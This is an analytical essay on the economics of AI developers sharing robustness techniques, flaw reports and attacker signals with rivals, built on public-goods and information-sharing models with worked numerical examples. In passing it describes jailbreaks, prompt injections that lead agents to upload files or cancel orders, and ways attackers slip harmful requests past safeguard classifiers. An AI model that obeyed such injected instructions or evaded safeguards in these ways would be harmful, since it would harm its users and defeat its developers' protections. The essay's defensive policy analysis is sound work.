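# Incentives for AI developers to share robustness techniques with competitors

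## What AI developers could share and who would benefit

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave, and a robustness technique is any method that improves it. Companies that build large AI models spend part of their budgets on this work, and much of what one company learns would also protect people who use another company's models. But the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, compete for the same customers, and it is not obvious that any of them gains by sharing its work with the others. Even so, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is working on AI safety issues with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

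Two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a locked car, but give the same steps when asked to write them as dialogue for a thief in a short story. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model wrongly obeys them. The user is usually innocent. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the assistant to upload the person's files to a stranger's server. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test on a vending machine that an AI agent runs in the company's office. The attacking program got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Researchers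 also speak of "direct" prompt injection when the user types the overriding instructions.

### How developers make a model robust

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and rewarding it for resisting. Researchers first used the idea on small image-recognition systems. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version at OpenAI, in which one model, also called GPT-Red, attacks a varied group of defender models. In each round, the attacker receives a goal (such as making the defender delete a directory), one place it may tamper with, such as a single search result or file, and a limited number of trial runs. It then submits its best attempt. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one only if it resists and still finishes the user's job, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Both sides then update,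 and as each improves, the other's task gets harder. On a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fell for only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That last figure somewhat overstates the model's robustness, since it measures resistance to the same attacker the model trained against, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

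A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. In the design that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced, the developer writes down categories of harmful and permitted content, generates many artificial examples from that document, and uses them to train two classifiers, one to screen the user's request and the other to screen the answer as it appears. The first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers got past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. The newer system therefore checks each answer together with its question, and a cheap first screen passes only suspicious exchanges to a more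 expensive one. The system flags 0.05% of traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts nobody found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Classifiers still make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones, so the defence also inconveniences honest users.

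Developers can monitor a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations, which users never see. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm: p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that the alternative, having a second language model read everything, adds cost and delay. A probe adds very little of either, because the main model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe settle the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a language model.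 This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the improved designs did little against attackers who keep adapting.

### Six things a developer could share

A developer could give a competitor robustness techniques, finished tools, test sets, reports of flaws, signs of particular attackers, or the results of testing the competitor's own model. Some of these remain useful when made public, but others are most useful while attackers don't know about them.

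Of the things AI developers could share, techniques lose the least value when published. Any company can copy the idea of a two-stage classifier from a paper, and an attacker who knows that the classifier exists still has to get past it. But a rival that copies an idea still has to build the defence. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with computing power on the scale of some of its largest training runs of that type, and a probe reads the activations of one particular model, so a rival must train its own. How much a publication helps attackers also depends on its level of detail. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the range of safeguards that members of the Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI companies, use or are researching, along with their known limitations. A description at that level gives an attacker little to work with, while the exact threshold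 at which a classifier fires, or the examples it learned from, would give an attacker much more.

Sharing finished tools saves competitors engineering work. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers a free, open-source library that runs probes inside the software serving live users and can stop an answer before the next word appears. Whether to share attack tools is a harder decision. OpenAI published how it trained GPT-Red but keeps the model private so that others cannot use the malicious skills it trained into it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) released both its defence and the small attacking models used to test it. The researchers reasoned that these attackers did not seem to carry over easily to frontier models and that stronger attacks were already in print. The two decisions are compatible because GPT-Red breaks models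 it has not encountered before, while the small attackers mostly do not.

Test sets are easy to copy, but they go out of date. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, plans to write jailbreak tests as code that outsiders can rerun, and to revise them periodically as new attacks appear. Revision is necessary because a model can learn to resist the attacks in a collection and remain vulnerable to all others, and attackers do not limit themselves to the collection. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) sets out to measure how far a fixed test overstates protection when the attacker gets ten tries at each harmful request, and its release includes 664 attacks that beat a defended model. Old attacks are still useful for checking that a new model has not become vulnerable to them again, and OpenAI's *Safety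 overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra for this purpose.

Reports of flaws are the most time-sensitive item to share. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that openly posting a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it is unsafe, because criminals can use it in the meantime. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity reflects the same concern. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for "discoverability", while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected supplier privately and publishes only after allowing time for a fix. Such reports can be valuable to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute,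 a government body, gave OpenAI more than a dozen, and OpenAI says they led to changes in its products, its enforcement and its classifiers.

Signs of particular attackers include the accounts, network addresses and working habits of a known group. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them among the information the forum's members exchange. It only makes sense to exchange these signs privately, because they become useless as soon as the attacker sees them. A criminal who knows that an address is on a list will get another one.

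The main danger of sharing results from tests of a rival's model is commercial. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models, found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost three weeks later. Meanwhile, Anthropic improved the model's safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Even so, the risk of a similar suspension could make a company reluctant to have competitors test its models closely.

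### How one developer's work reaches a rival's users

A competitor benefits most directly by adopting the method. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed a type of probe that works better on long texts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it as a baseline, designed alternatives, and applied what they learned to the probes that now monitor for cyber misuse in Google's Gemini. They wrote up the result as a case study for other frontier developers, so Anthropic can benefit in turn.

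Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so one report could protect the users of all of them if it reached every affected company. Reports may often not be shared that widely. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who report through the private bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic sign confidentiality agreements that leave it unclear whether they may warn other affected companies.

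A developer's better defences can benefit its rivals even if they learn nothing about the techniques, because some attackers who would have gone on to try other models will give up. Better defences make attacks take longer. Jailbreaks that worked on every test question took an average of 27 hours to find against Anthropic's older classifiers. Only one such jailbreak beat the version that reads the question and answer together, and it took 100 hours. One case is thin evidence, but the increase is in the expected direction.

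Other attackers will move to the rival, and this displacement means that one company's improvement harms another company's users. The Amazon episode shows how easily attackers can switch. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it named the models. Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and no classifier can stop them there. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, copies abilities without the safeguards. If the copy is open-weight, its users can use those abilities without restriction.

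Finally, a catastrophe involving any one company's model could lead to hasty laws, lawsuits and public distrust that affect the whole industry. A developer that prevents one may therefore also protect its competitors, even if they never learn of it. This benefit is the hardest to observe because the catastrophe never happens.

Economists call all of these effects spillovers, meaning benefits or harms to parties other than the one who made the decision. The size and sign of the spillovers determine what kind of good robustness is. A public good can be used without being used up, and it is hard to exclude others from it. A published technique comes close to this. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can keep outsiders out. Flaw reports that circulate only among the companies in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement fit that description. A classifier running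 on Anthropic's servers is neither, since it screens only Anthropic's traffic, even if its design is published. When exclusion is hard, developers are tempted to free ride by relying on others' spending instead of contributing.

### Three answers

There are three competing views on whether developers have enough reason to share. Each could be right about only some of the material, because a probe design has little in common with an unfixed jailbreak.

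One view is that developers gain more than they lose by sharing robustness techniques. They get useful information in return, attackers lose tricks that work everywhere, and a disaster that would hurt everyone becomes less likely. The Frontier Model Forum says that its first year of exchanges brought concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, although it gives no figures and depends on those firms for funding. On this view, competitors will share without much prodding once they have a safe channel, and they mainly need clear law and some trust.

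Another possible explanation for limited sharing is that robustness is an underfunded public good. A developer bears the whole cost of a technique but receives only part of the benefit, so it spends less on developing techniques and makes less effort to share them than the users of all models together would want. Goodwill and a mailing list would not close that gap, but outside funding or legal duties might. One way to test this explanation is to see whether sharing increases after such funding or duties are introduced.

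The last claim is that defences are often better kept private. Publishing a defence lets attackers practise against it, and attackers who had gone elsewhere may return to the developer that shared it. If this is right, attacks should succeed more often after a defence becomes public, and forcing developers to disclose their defences could make the users of every model less safe.

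## Theory: when security is a public good

How much a developer will spend on protection that its rivals also enjoy depends on how the developers' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied them to computer security, using city walls as an example. If everyone works on one wall and only its overall strength counts, security depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest point, security depends on the smallest individual effort (a "weakest-link" good). If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, security depends on the largest individual effort (the "best-shot" case).

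### A worked example

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, can each spend money on robustness. Complete protection would be worth $10 million to Alder and $6 million to Birch, perhaps because Alder has more customers. Each unit of effort costs $1 million, and x units stop a fraction P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) of attacks. One unit stops 63% of attacks, two stop 86% and three stop 95%, so each unit adds less than the one before.

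A developer adds effort until any more would cost more than it is worth. The slope of P is e^(−x), so Alder on its own stops where 10e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 10 = 2.30. Birch on its own stops at ln 6 = 1.79. The table compares the developers' separate choices with what would be best for them jointly. The separate choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

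| What counts | What they choose | Protection | Best for both jointly | Who free rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Alder 2.30, Birch 0 | 90% | 2.77 in total (94%) | Birch |
| Least effort | At best, 1.79 each | 83% | 2.08 each (88%) | Nobody |
| Greatest effort | Alder 2.30, Birch 0; or Birch 1.79, Alder 0 | 90% or 83% | 2.77 by one of them (94%) | Birch or Alder |

When protection depends on the companies' total effort, Alder ends up doing all the work. If Birch started with 1.79, Alder would add 0.51 to reach 2.30. At that level another dollar of effort is worth only 60 cents to Birch, so Birch would cut back and Alder would make up the difference until Birch did nothing. Alder stops at 2.30 because it ignores what its work is worth to Birch. Someone who owned both companies would value protection at $16 million and continue to ln 16 = 2.77.

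The shortfall costs Alder and Birch only about $130,000 between them, but it grows with the number of beneficiaries. Six developers who each valued protection at $10 million would still provide 2.30 in total, while the best level would rise to ln 60 = 4.09. Attacks would then succeed 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% at the best level, and the six would together lose about $3.2 million.

When only the least effort counts, anything a developer does beyond its rival's level is wasted. Alder would match Birch up to 2.30, but Birch would match Alder only up to 1.79, so 1.79 each is the most they can sustain. Neither free rides, because a developer that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection. This level is slightly below what a joint owner would choose. Raising both developers' effort by one unit costs $2 million in total, so a joint owner would stop where 16e^(−x) = 2, at ln 8 = 2.08.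 A more serious problem is that 1.79 is only the best of many equilibria. If each developer expects the other to do 0.5, both will do 0.5, and the same is true at zero.

When only the greatest effort counts, one developer provides all of it, and that need not be the one that cares most. If Alder provides 2.30, Birch has no reason to do anything. But if Birch provides 1.79, Alder gets 83% protection for free, worth $8.33 million. Alder can't add to Birch's effort, as it could if total effort counted. It would have to pay for the whole 2.30 itself, for a net benefit of $6.70 million, so it free rides. Varian names only the outcome in which Alder provides the effort, but with these numbers the outcome in which Birch does is also an equilibrium. A joint owner would want a single developer to provide 2.77.

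### Who gains from sharing

Suppose that both developers at first keep their work secret. Alder spends $2.30 million on defences and comes out $6.70 million ahead. Birch spends $1.79 million and comes out $3.21 million ahead. If Alder then shares its work with Birch, and the work protects Birch equally well, Birch can stop spending and have 90% protection. Birch is now $5.40 million ahead, while Alder is still $6.70 million ahead.

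Sharing is therefore worth $2.19 million to Birch and nothing to Alder. Alder has no reason to refuse, but even a small cost, such as a few weeks of lawyers' time, would deter it. Birch could give Alder a reason to share by offering money or some of its own work in return.

Alder has a better reason to share when protection depends on the lower of the two efforts. Suppose its techniques would cut Birch's cost from $1 million to $600,000 a unit of effort. Birch would then stop where 6e^(−x) = 0.6, which is also at 2.30 units. Protection would rise from 83% to 90% for both, and Alder's net gain would rise by about $160,000, from $6.54 million to $6.70 million, even if Birch paid nothing for the techniques.

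### Getting everyone to a high level

In the least-effort case, developers need to be confident about what the others will do. Varian finds that this problem disappears if they choose in turn and can see earlier choices. Alder would choose 1.79, knowing that Birch would match it. A visible commitment by one developer can therefore help.

When security depends on total effort, moving early can reduce protection. If Alder could commit to doing nothing, Birch would provide 1.79. Alder's net gain would rise from $6.70 million to $8.33 million, but protection for both would fall from 90% to 83%.

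Experiments with human players broadly support the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three cases with players who moved one after another. They expected the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case, and the results strongly confirmed this. They note that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One explanation they offer is that the theory assumes contributions simply add up, which is not always true.

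Coordination is harder when people choose at the same time. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picked a level of effort without knowing the others' choices. A player's earnings rose with the lowest choice in the group and fell with the player's own effort. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen the highest level. In large groups, choices sank to the lowest level within a few rounds, whereas most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest. The number of frontier developers is between these group sizes. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum also have an advantage over the players because they can talk to each other about what they are doing, which the players could not.

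Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, describe a related problem, in which a firm benefits less from its own precautions if other firms take none. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in itself, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

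Suppose there are two firms, and each has a 20% risk of causing itself a $100 million loss if it is unprotected. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 10% risk that a loss spreads from that firm. Protection removes a firm's direct risk but not the risk of a loss spreading from the other firm.

If the other firm is protected, protection saves a firm an expected $20 million. If the other firm is unprotected, a firm without protection expects to lose $28 million: $20 million from its own direct risk, plus $8 million from a 10% chance of contagion in the 80% of cases where it has not already suffered the loss. With protection, it still expects to lose $10 million from contagion. Protection therefore saves it only $18 million, because it makes no difference when a bomb from the other firm would have caused the loss anyway. A firm will invest at any cost below $20 million if the other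 does, but only below $18 million if the other does not. The table below shows a firm's expected cost, including any spending on protection, when protection costs $19 million.

| | Other firm invests | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | $19 million | $29 million |
| This firm does not | $20 million | $28 million |

Neither firm wants to stop investing if both already invest, and neither wants to start if the other hasn't, although each would save $9 million if both invested. At this price, credible assurances from each firm that it will invest would be enough to get both to do so. At a price of $25 million, both firms would still prefer joint protection to none, but each would save money by not investing, whatever the other did. Assurances would then not be enough, and the firms would need a subsidy, a fine or an enforceable agreement.

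Having many unprotected neighbours can greatly weaken a firm's incentive to protect itself. On a computer network, an intruder who reaches one machine can often reach the rest easily. If each unprotected neighbour added its own 10% risk, a firm with ten of them would save only about $7 million by protecting itself (20 × 0.9^10). Kunreuther and Heal note that the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. The effect is milder for airlines, because a dangerous bag can transfer to only one other airline.

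The process also works in reverse, since each firm that invests makes investing more worthwhile for the next. Once every airline checks its bags thoroughly, none has a reason to dismantle its system. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extend the model to firms that differ from one another and give conditions under which a few investors tip the rest into investing or set off a cascade. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* reports that they would combine regulation, insurance and outside inspections to reach that point.

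### Which case fits which AI problem

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, applies the three cases to AI. It gives robustness techniques as an example of a best shot, because others could widely adopt a breakthrough once someone made it. It concludes that resources should go to a few key technical problems, and that the solutions should then reach everyone.

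The greatest-effort model seems right for inventing a technique. If one team designs a much better classifier, nine worse designs add little. The idea spreads easily, but each rival still has to build the defence for its own model, so the protection each company's customers get depends largely on what that company does with the idea.

Finding flaws is closer to total effort. If every hour of searching has the same chance of turning up a particular jailbreak, the probability that somebody has found it after x units of searching is 1 − e^(−x), the formula from the worked example, no matter who did the searching. In practice, a second team probably adds more than the formula implies, because it will look in places the first team wouldn't. But the efforts only add up if the flaw affects several companies' models and the finder tells all of them. Otherwise each company has to do its own search.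 If they share, the total-effort model implies that the developer with the most to lose will do most of the searching while the others rely on its reports.

Keeping a dangerous capability from someone who can choose any model is a weakest-link problem. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one model that will provide them. Blomquist and colleagues compare weakest-link problems in AI with disease control, where an outbreak in one place can cross borders. They would prioritize basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. If one capable model has no working safeguards, further spending by everyone else does little to reduce this danger. An open-weight model whose users can remove its safeguards reduces overall protection to near zero for any dangerous capability it has.

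But only AI models that can provide the dangerous help count as links in the chain. If only two companies' models can do something dangerous, both companies have a strong reason to help each other guard against it, just as Alder gained by helping Birch. That reason weakens once an unguarded model can do the same. So sharing safeguards against a particular danger is most valuable early on, while few models have the capability. The weakest-link model also assumes that attackers know which AI model has the weakest safeguards and can easily get access to it. When either assumption is false, better safeguards on the other AI models still stop some attackers.

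Prompt injection doesn't fit any of the three cases neatly. The harm falls mainly on customers of the company whose agent obeyed the hidden instructions, so that company has a private reason to prevent it. Interdependent security describes the problem better once agents from different companies read each other's messages, since an attacker who takes over one company's weak agent might use it to harm a partner that has hardened its own.

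The companies' reputations also depend on one another. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a catastrophe at one AI developer could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power. A developer that cuts corners keeps the savings but bears only part of the damage. Trout adds that good intentions would not entirely solve this. If many developers independently judge whether a step is safe, the most optimistic one, which is also the most likely to be wrong, determines whether the step is taken.

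### Paying for robustness together

If developers underinvest because they ignore the benefit to others, the law can make them count it. Varian shows that with total effort, the right fine equals the others' losses and falls on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. If Alder had to pay $6 million whenever protection failed, it would act as though $16 million were at stake and provide 2.77. Such a fine does not work in general for weakest-link goods, because both sides have to make an effort and a fully compensated victim would have no reason to. For these, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of care, here 2.08, and any party that falls short pays for the other's loss.

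Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of public goods could discourage companies from investing in safety research if they expect to pay for it and then have to give away the results. One answer is to make the beneficiaries pay for the research jointly, as Trout proposes.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks that competition already rewards some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a company that fixes the problem wins business. Research into rare catastrophes brings no such reward. A company must pay for it up front, while rivals can use many of the results. Competition may make this worse, because each company then has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost.

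Trout would therefore require the few developers at the frontier to insure themselves against specified catastrophes, with coverage of around $2 billion or more. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered only itself. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders and returns any surplus to them. If all the frontier developers joined the same mutual, it could fund safety research from their premiums without any competing insurer benefiting. In effect, the law would push them into a joint research venture. In the worked example, a mutual owned by both Alder and Birch would count the full $16 million and have reason to fund 2.77.

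American car insurers set some precedent by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout admits that such cooperation between insurers is the exception, and expects more from mutuals because their owners are also the ones at risk. If AI developers failed to form a mutual, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover collectively, at higher premiums.

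The proposal suits accidents better than robustness. The required cover would include some disasters that criminals cause with an AI model, but Trout finds that insurers have more trouble reducing losses from deliberate attacks. Cyber insurers have so far struggled to coordinate their customers' defences. A mutual would also be unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products. It would cover only frontier developers, and could leave out the company whose weak or open-weight model an attacker would choose. Unless the mutual published its research, that research would be a club good.

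Trout and Varian also support different liability rules. Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Varian's rule is negligence, under which courts tend to judge care by common industry practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then keep claims down by keeping that practice undemanding. It would make laggards catch up, but it would have little interest in research that raised the standard for everyone. Varian's rule could still help a good deal with weakest-link problems, where getting laggards to catch up is most of what matters, but it looks like a poor choice for encouraging developers to invent better techniques.

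### What the models assume away

In Varian's three cases, whatever one party produces automatically protects the others, but an AI developer can keep a technique to itself. The theory therefore explains why companies might do too little research better than why they would hide the results. Alder neither gained nor lost anything by sharing with Birch. To explain a refusal, one has to assume that sharing would hurt Alder, and an obvious possible reason is that the two compete for customers.

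The models also treat protection as separate from the rest of the product. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a developer that shares it may give away a commercial or military advantage. They regard monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-response procedures as fairly easy to separate from capabilities, and reliability improvements as much harder. For sensitive work, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or leaving out technical details.

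Another difficulty is that Kunreuther and Heal assume every firm knows the risks and costs exactly, whereas AI developers have only rough estimates of how much harm a safeguard prevents and can't easily see how much effort a rival is making. This matters most for weakest-link goods, because a developer that underestimates its rivals' effort will cut its own to match.

Attackers barely appear in most of these models. Kunreuther and Heal treat the risks as fixed, though they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to new security measures. The worked example omits the possibility that publishing a defence helps someone defeat it, in which case sharing could make both companies less protected.

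Varian analyses a simple contest between a defender and an attacker, each with a cost of effort and a prize, in which the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to prize, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. A shared technique that lowered the defender's cost could therefore have little effect on attacks for a long time, then stop them altogether once the defender's ratio fell below the attacker's. But the contest has only one target, so an attacker who gives up cannot switch to another.

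## Theory: when a competitor gains by sharing

In the earlier example, Alder had no reason either to share its work with Birch or to refuse. Economists get firmer answers from models in which companies choose how much to share and a rival's security affects a company's own profits. These answers differ, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how a safer rival affects the company that helped it.

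### Cheaper security, and a reason to hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that can each suffer a costly breach. An industry body first sets the fraction of security work that each firm must share. Each firm then chooses how much to spend on security to minimize the sum of that spending and its expected losses.

In the simplest version, a dollar of shared work protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. Each firm therefore spends what it would have spent alone, minus the value of the work it receives from the other. Suppose both must share half their work. Alder's spending falls from $2.30 million to $1.88 million, and Birch's from $1.79 million to $0.85 million. Each firm's own spending plus half of the other's still equals what it would have spent alone, so protection stays at 90% for Alder and 83% for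 Birch. Together they save $1.36 million.

Sharing can also raise a firm's protection if the firm receives work that its own spending can't easily replace. In one of the paper's formulas, the chance of a breach is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is what it receives. Take two identical firms that would each lose 100 in a breach. Without sharing, each spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If they share three quarters of their work, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%.

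With a different formula, protection gets slightly worse. The firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than its expected losses increase, but customers who would suffer in a breach get none of that saving. Protection improves only if, at the old level of protection, another dollar of the firm's own spending would reduce the chance of a breach more with the shared information than without it.

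All this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. Suppose instead that each firm chooses what fraction to share, and Birch shares half. If Alder also shares half, it spends $1.88 million, as before. If Alder shares nothing, Birch has to spend the full $1.79 million on its own protection. Half of that work reaches Alder, which then needs to spend only $1.41 million and so saves $0.47 million by withholding. Birch has a similar incentive to withhold, and once either firm shares nothing, the other gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives nobody shares.

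Their remedy, like Varian's fine, makes each firm pay for the other's losses. The industry body would charge Alder the amount Birch actually lost to attacks, and pay Alder a fixed sum equal to the losses Birch could expect if both firms shared everything and spent the right amount. In the example, that sum is $375,000. Alder can't change the fixed payment, so it gains by reducing Birch's losses. If both firms do what is best for the pair, the charges and payments cancel out on average. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk.

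In their model, Gordon and colleagues deliberately assume that a firm's profits do not change when its rival suffers a breach. This leaves out one obvious reason for refusing to share, because a firm that wins customers from a rival's breach would, as they acknowledge, have some reason to let it happen.

### When a safer rival is good for profits

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers to the model. Two firms, Alder and Birch, sell similar products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and what fraction of its security information to share. Both then set their prices. Alder's investment makes its own product more attractive and may draw customers away from Birch. The information Alder shares makes Birch's product more attractive, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from its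 competitor's experience. Sharing also risks leaks about Alder's weaknesses, which deter customers.

Helping Birch can still be profitable for Alder, because it can lead Birch to raise its price. Suppose a company loses 1,000 sales for each dollar it adds to its price, and 500 of those sales go to the other company. If Alder's information would let Birch make 10,000 more sales at the old prices, Birch raises its price by $5.33. Alder can then charge $1.33 more and still sell slightly more than before. If customers switch more readily, so that 800 of every 1,000 lost sales go to the other company, Alder's price rises by $2.38. If nobody switches, Alder's price doesn't rise. Leaving leaks aside, sharing is therefore worth more between close rivals than between companies that barely compete.

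In this model, investment and sharing reinforce each other because a company that invests more has more to share. When one company does more of either, the other's best response is to do more of both. In Gordon and colleagues' model, by contrast, one company's work lets the other cut back.

The result depends on how customers behave. If they think less of a company for receiving its rival's information, neither company shares anything. Investment in security must also not take too many customers from the rival. Suppose a company gains one unit of demand from each unit it invests. Let h be the demand it loses when its rival invests one more unit, d the demand it gains from each unit of investment that the rival shares, and s the smaller of the two companies' sharing fractions. Investment and sharing are sure to reinforce each other if h ≤ ds + b₂/(2b₁), where b₁ is the number of sales a company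 loses when it raises its price by one dollar and b₂ is the number of those that go to the rival. If 500 of 1,000 lost sales go to the rival and neither company shares yet, this condition becomes h ≤ 0.25.

Gal-Or and Ghose find that a company has less incentive to share information that lowers a rival's security costs per sale, because the rival can then charge less, which hurts the company that shared. This concern applies to AI developers because safeguard classifiers and monitors run on every request, so a cheaper design reduces the cost of serving each customer. Google DeepMind published its cheaper monitoring method anyway, so either the saving was too small to affect prices or the company had other reasons to publish.

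The mechanism also works only if customers notice. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of security companies that sell to corporations such as Citibank and Lockheed Martin. A business choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts might look just as closely. Most users of a free chatbot probably don't know what its developer learned from a competitor, and they pay no price that the developer could raise.

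Even when these conditions hold, companies acting separately share less than would maximize their joint profits. The level that maximizes joint profits is itself lower than the level that is best for companies and customers together. Coordination on sharing therefore helps, provided the companies do not also use it to fix prices.

### Know-how traded between rivals

Engineers at competing companies sometimes help one another without any formal agreement. von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied this among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. The study drew on interviews, mostly by telephone, with managers at the four largest producers and six others picked at random. All ten firms said they traded know-how about their production processes, in some cases with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers free of charge. von Hippel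 also added Quanex to the study because other firms had described it as an exception. Quanex refused to trade and believed it had nothing to learn from the minimills.

Managers insisted that the exchanges be reciprocal, and a calculation shows why firms might want them. Let R be the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR the extra profit it makes if the rival doesn't have it. Two firms each start with a different piece. Each earns 2R if they trade and R + ΔR if they don't, so trading is better for both when R is greater than ΔR.

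With R = 3 and ΔR = 1, each firm gets 6 by trading and 4 by not trading. A firm that takes without giving gets 7 and leaves the other with 3, so each firm is tempted to cheat, but a firm that cheats is likely to lose later trades. If ΔR is 5 instead, each firm gets 6 by trading and 8 by not trading.

Alder and Birch are also more likely to share if they expect to trade again. If Alder stopped sharing, it would save $0.47 million in the first year. But if Birch responded by never sharing again, Alder would be $0.43 million worse off in every later year than if both had continued. Alder should keep sharing if it expects the arrangement to last a few years. Birch will keep sharing only if it can tell when Alder is withholding techniques.

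The value of exclusive know-how can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract, and resumed once it was awarded. If AI developers behave similarly, they will be least willing to share just before they launch a model.

Most of the know-how firms traded was useful but not vital, and any competent engineer could have worked it out with enough time and money. An improvement to the way a probe handles long prompts probably fits that description, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's costly attacking model, probably doesn't. The evidence comes from a small sample of firms describing their own behaviour, and the practice varies between industries. Makers of waferboard, a wood panel similar to plywood, appeared to trade widely, while companies that work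 with powdered metals rarely did.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a technique that would cut a rival's yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. An incident at the rival would cost the developer k, because the public would lose trust in AI and governments would impose new rules on everyone. It would also bring the developer g in customers leaving the rival. If r is what the developer gets in return for the technique, and c is the value of the lead it gives up plus the cost of any leaks, sharing pays when

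0.06(k − g) + r > c.

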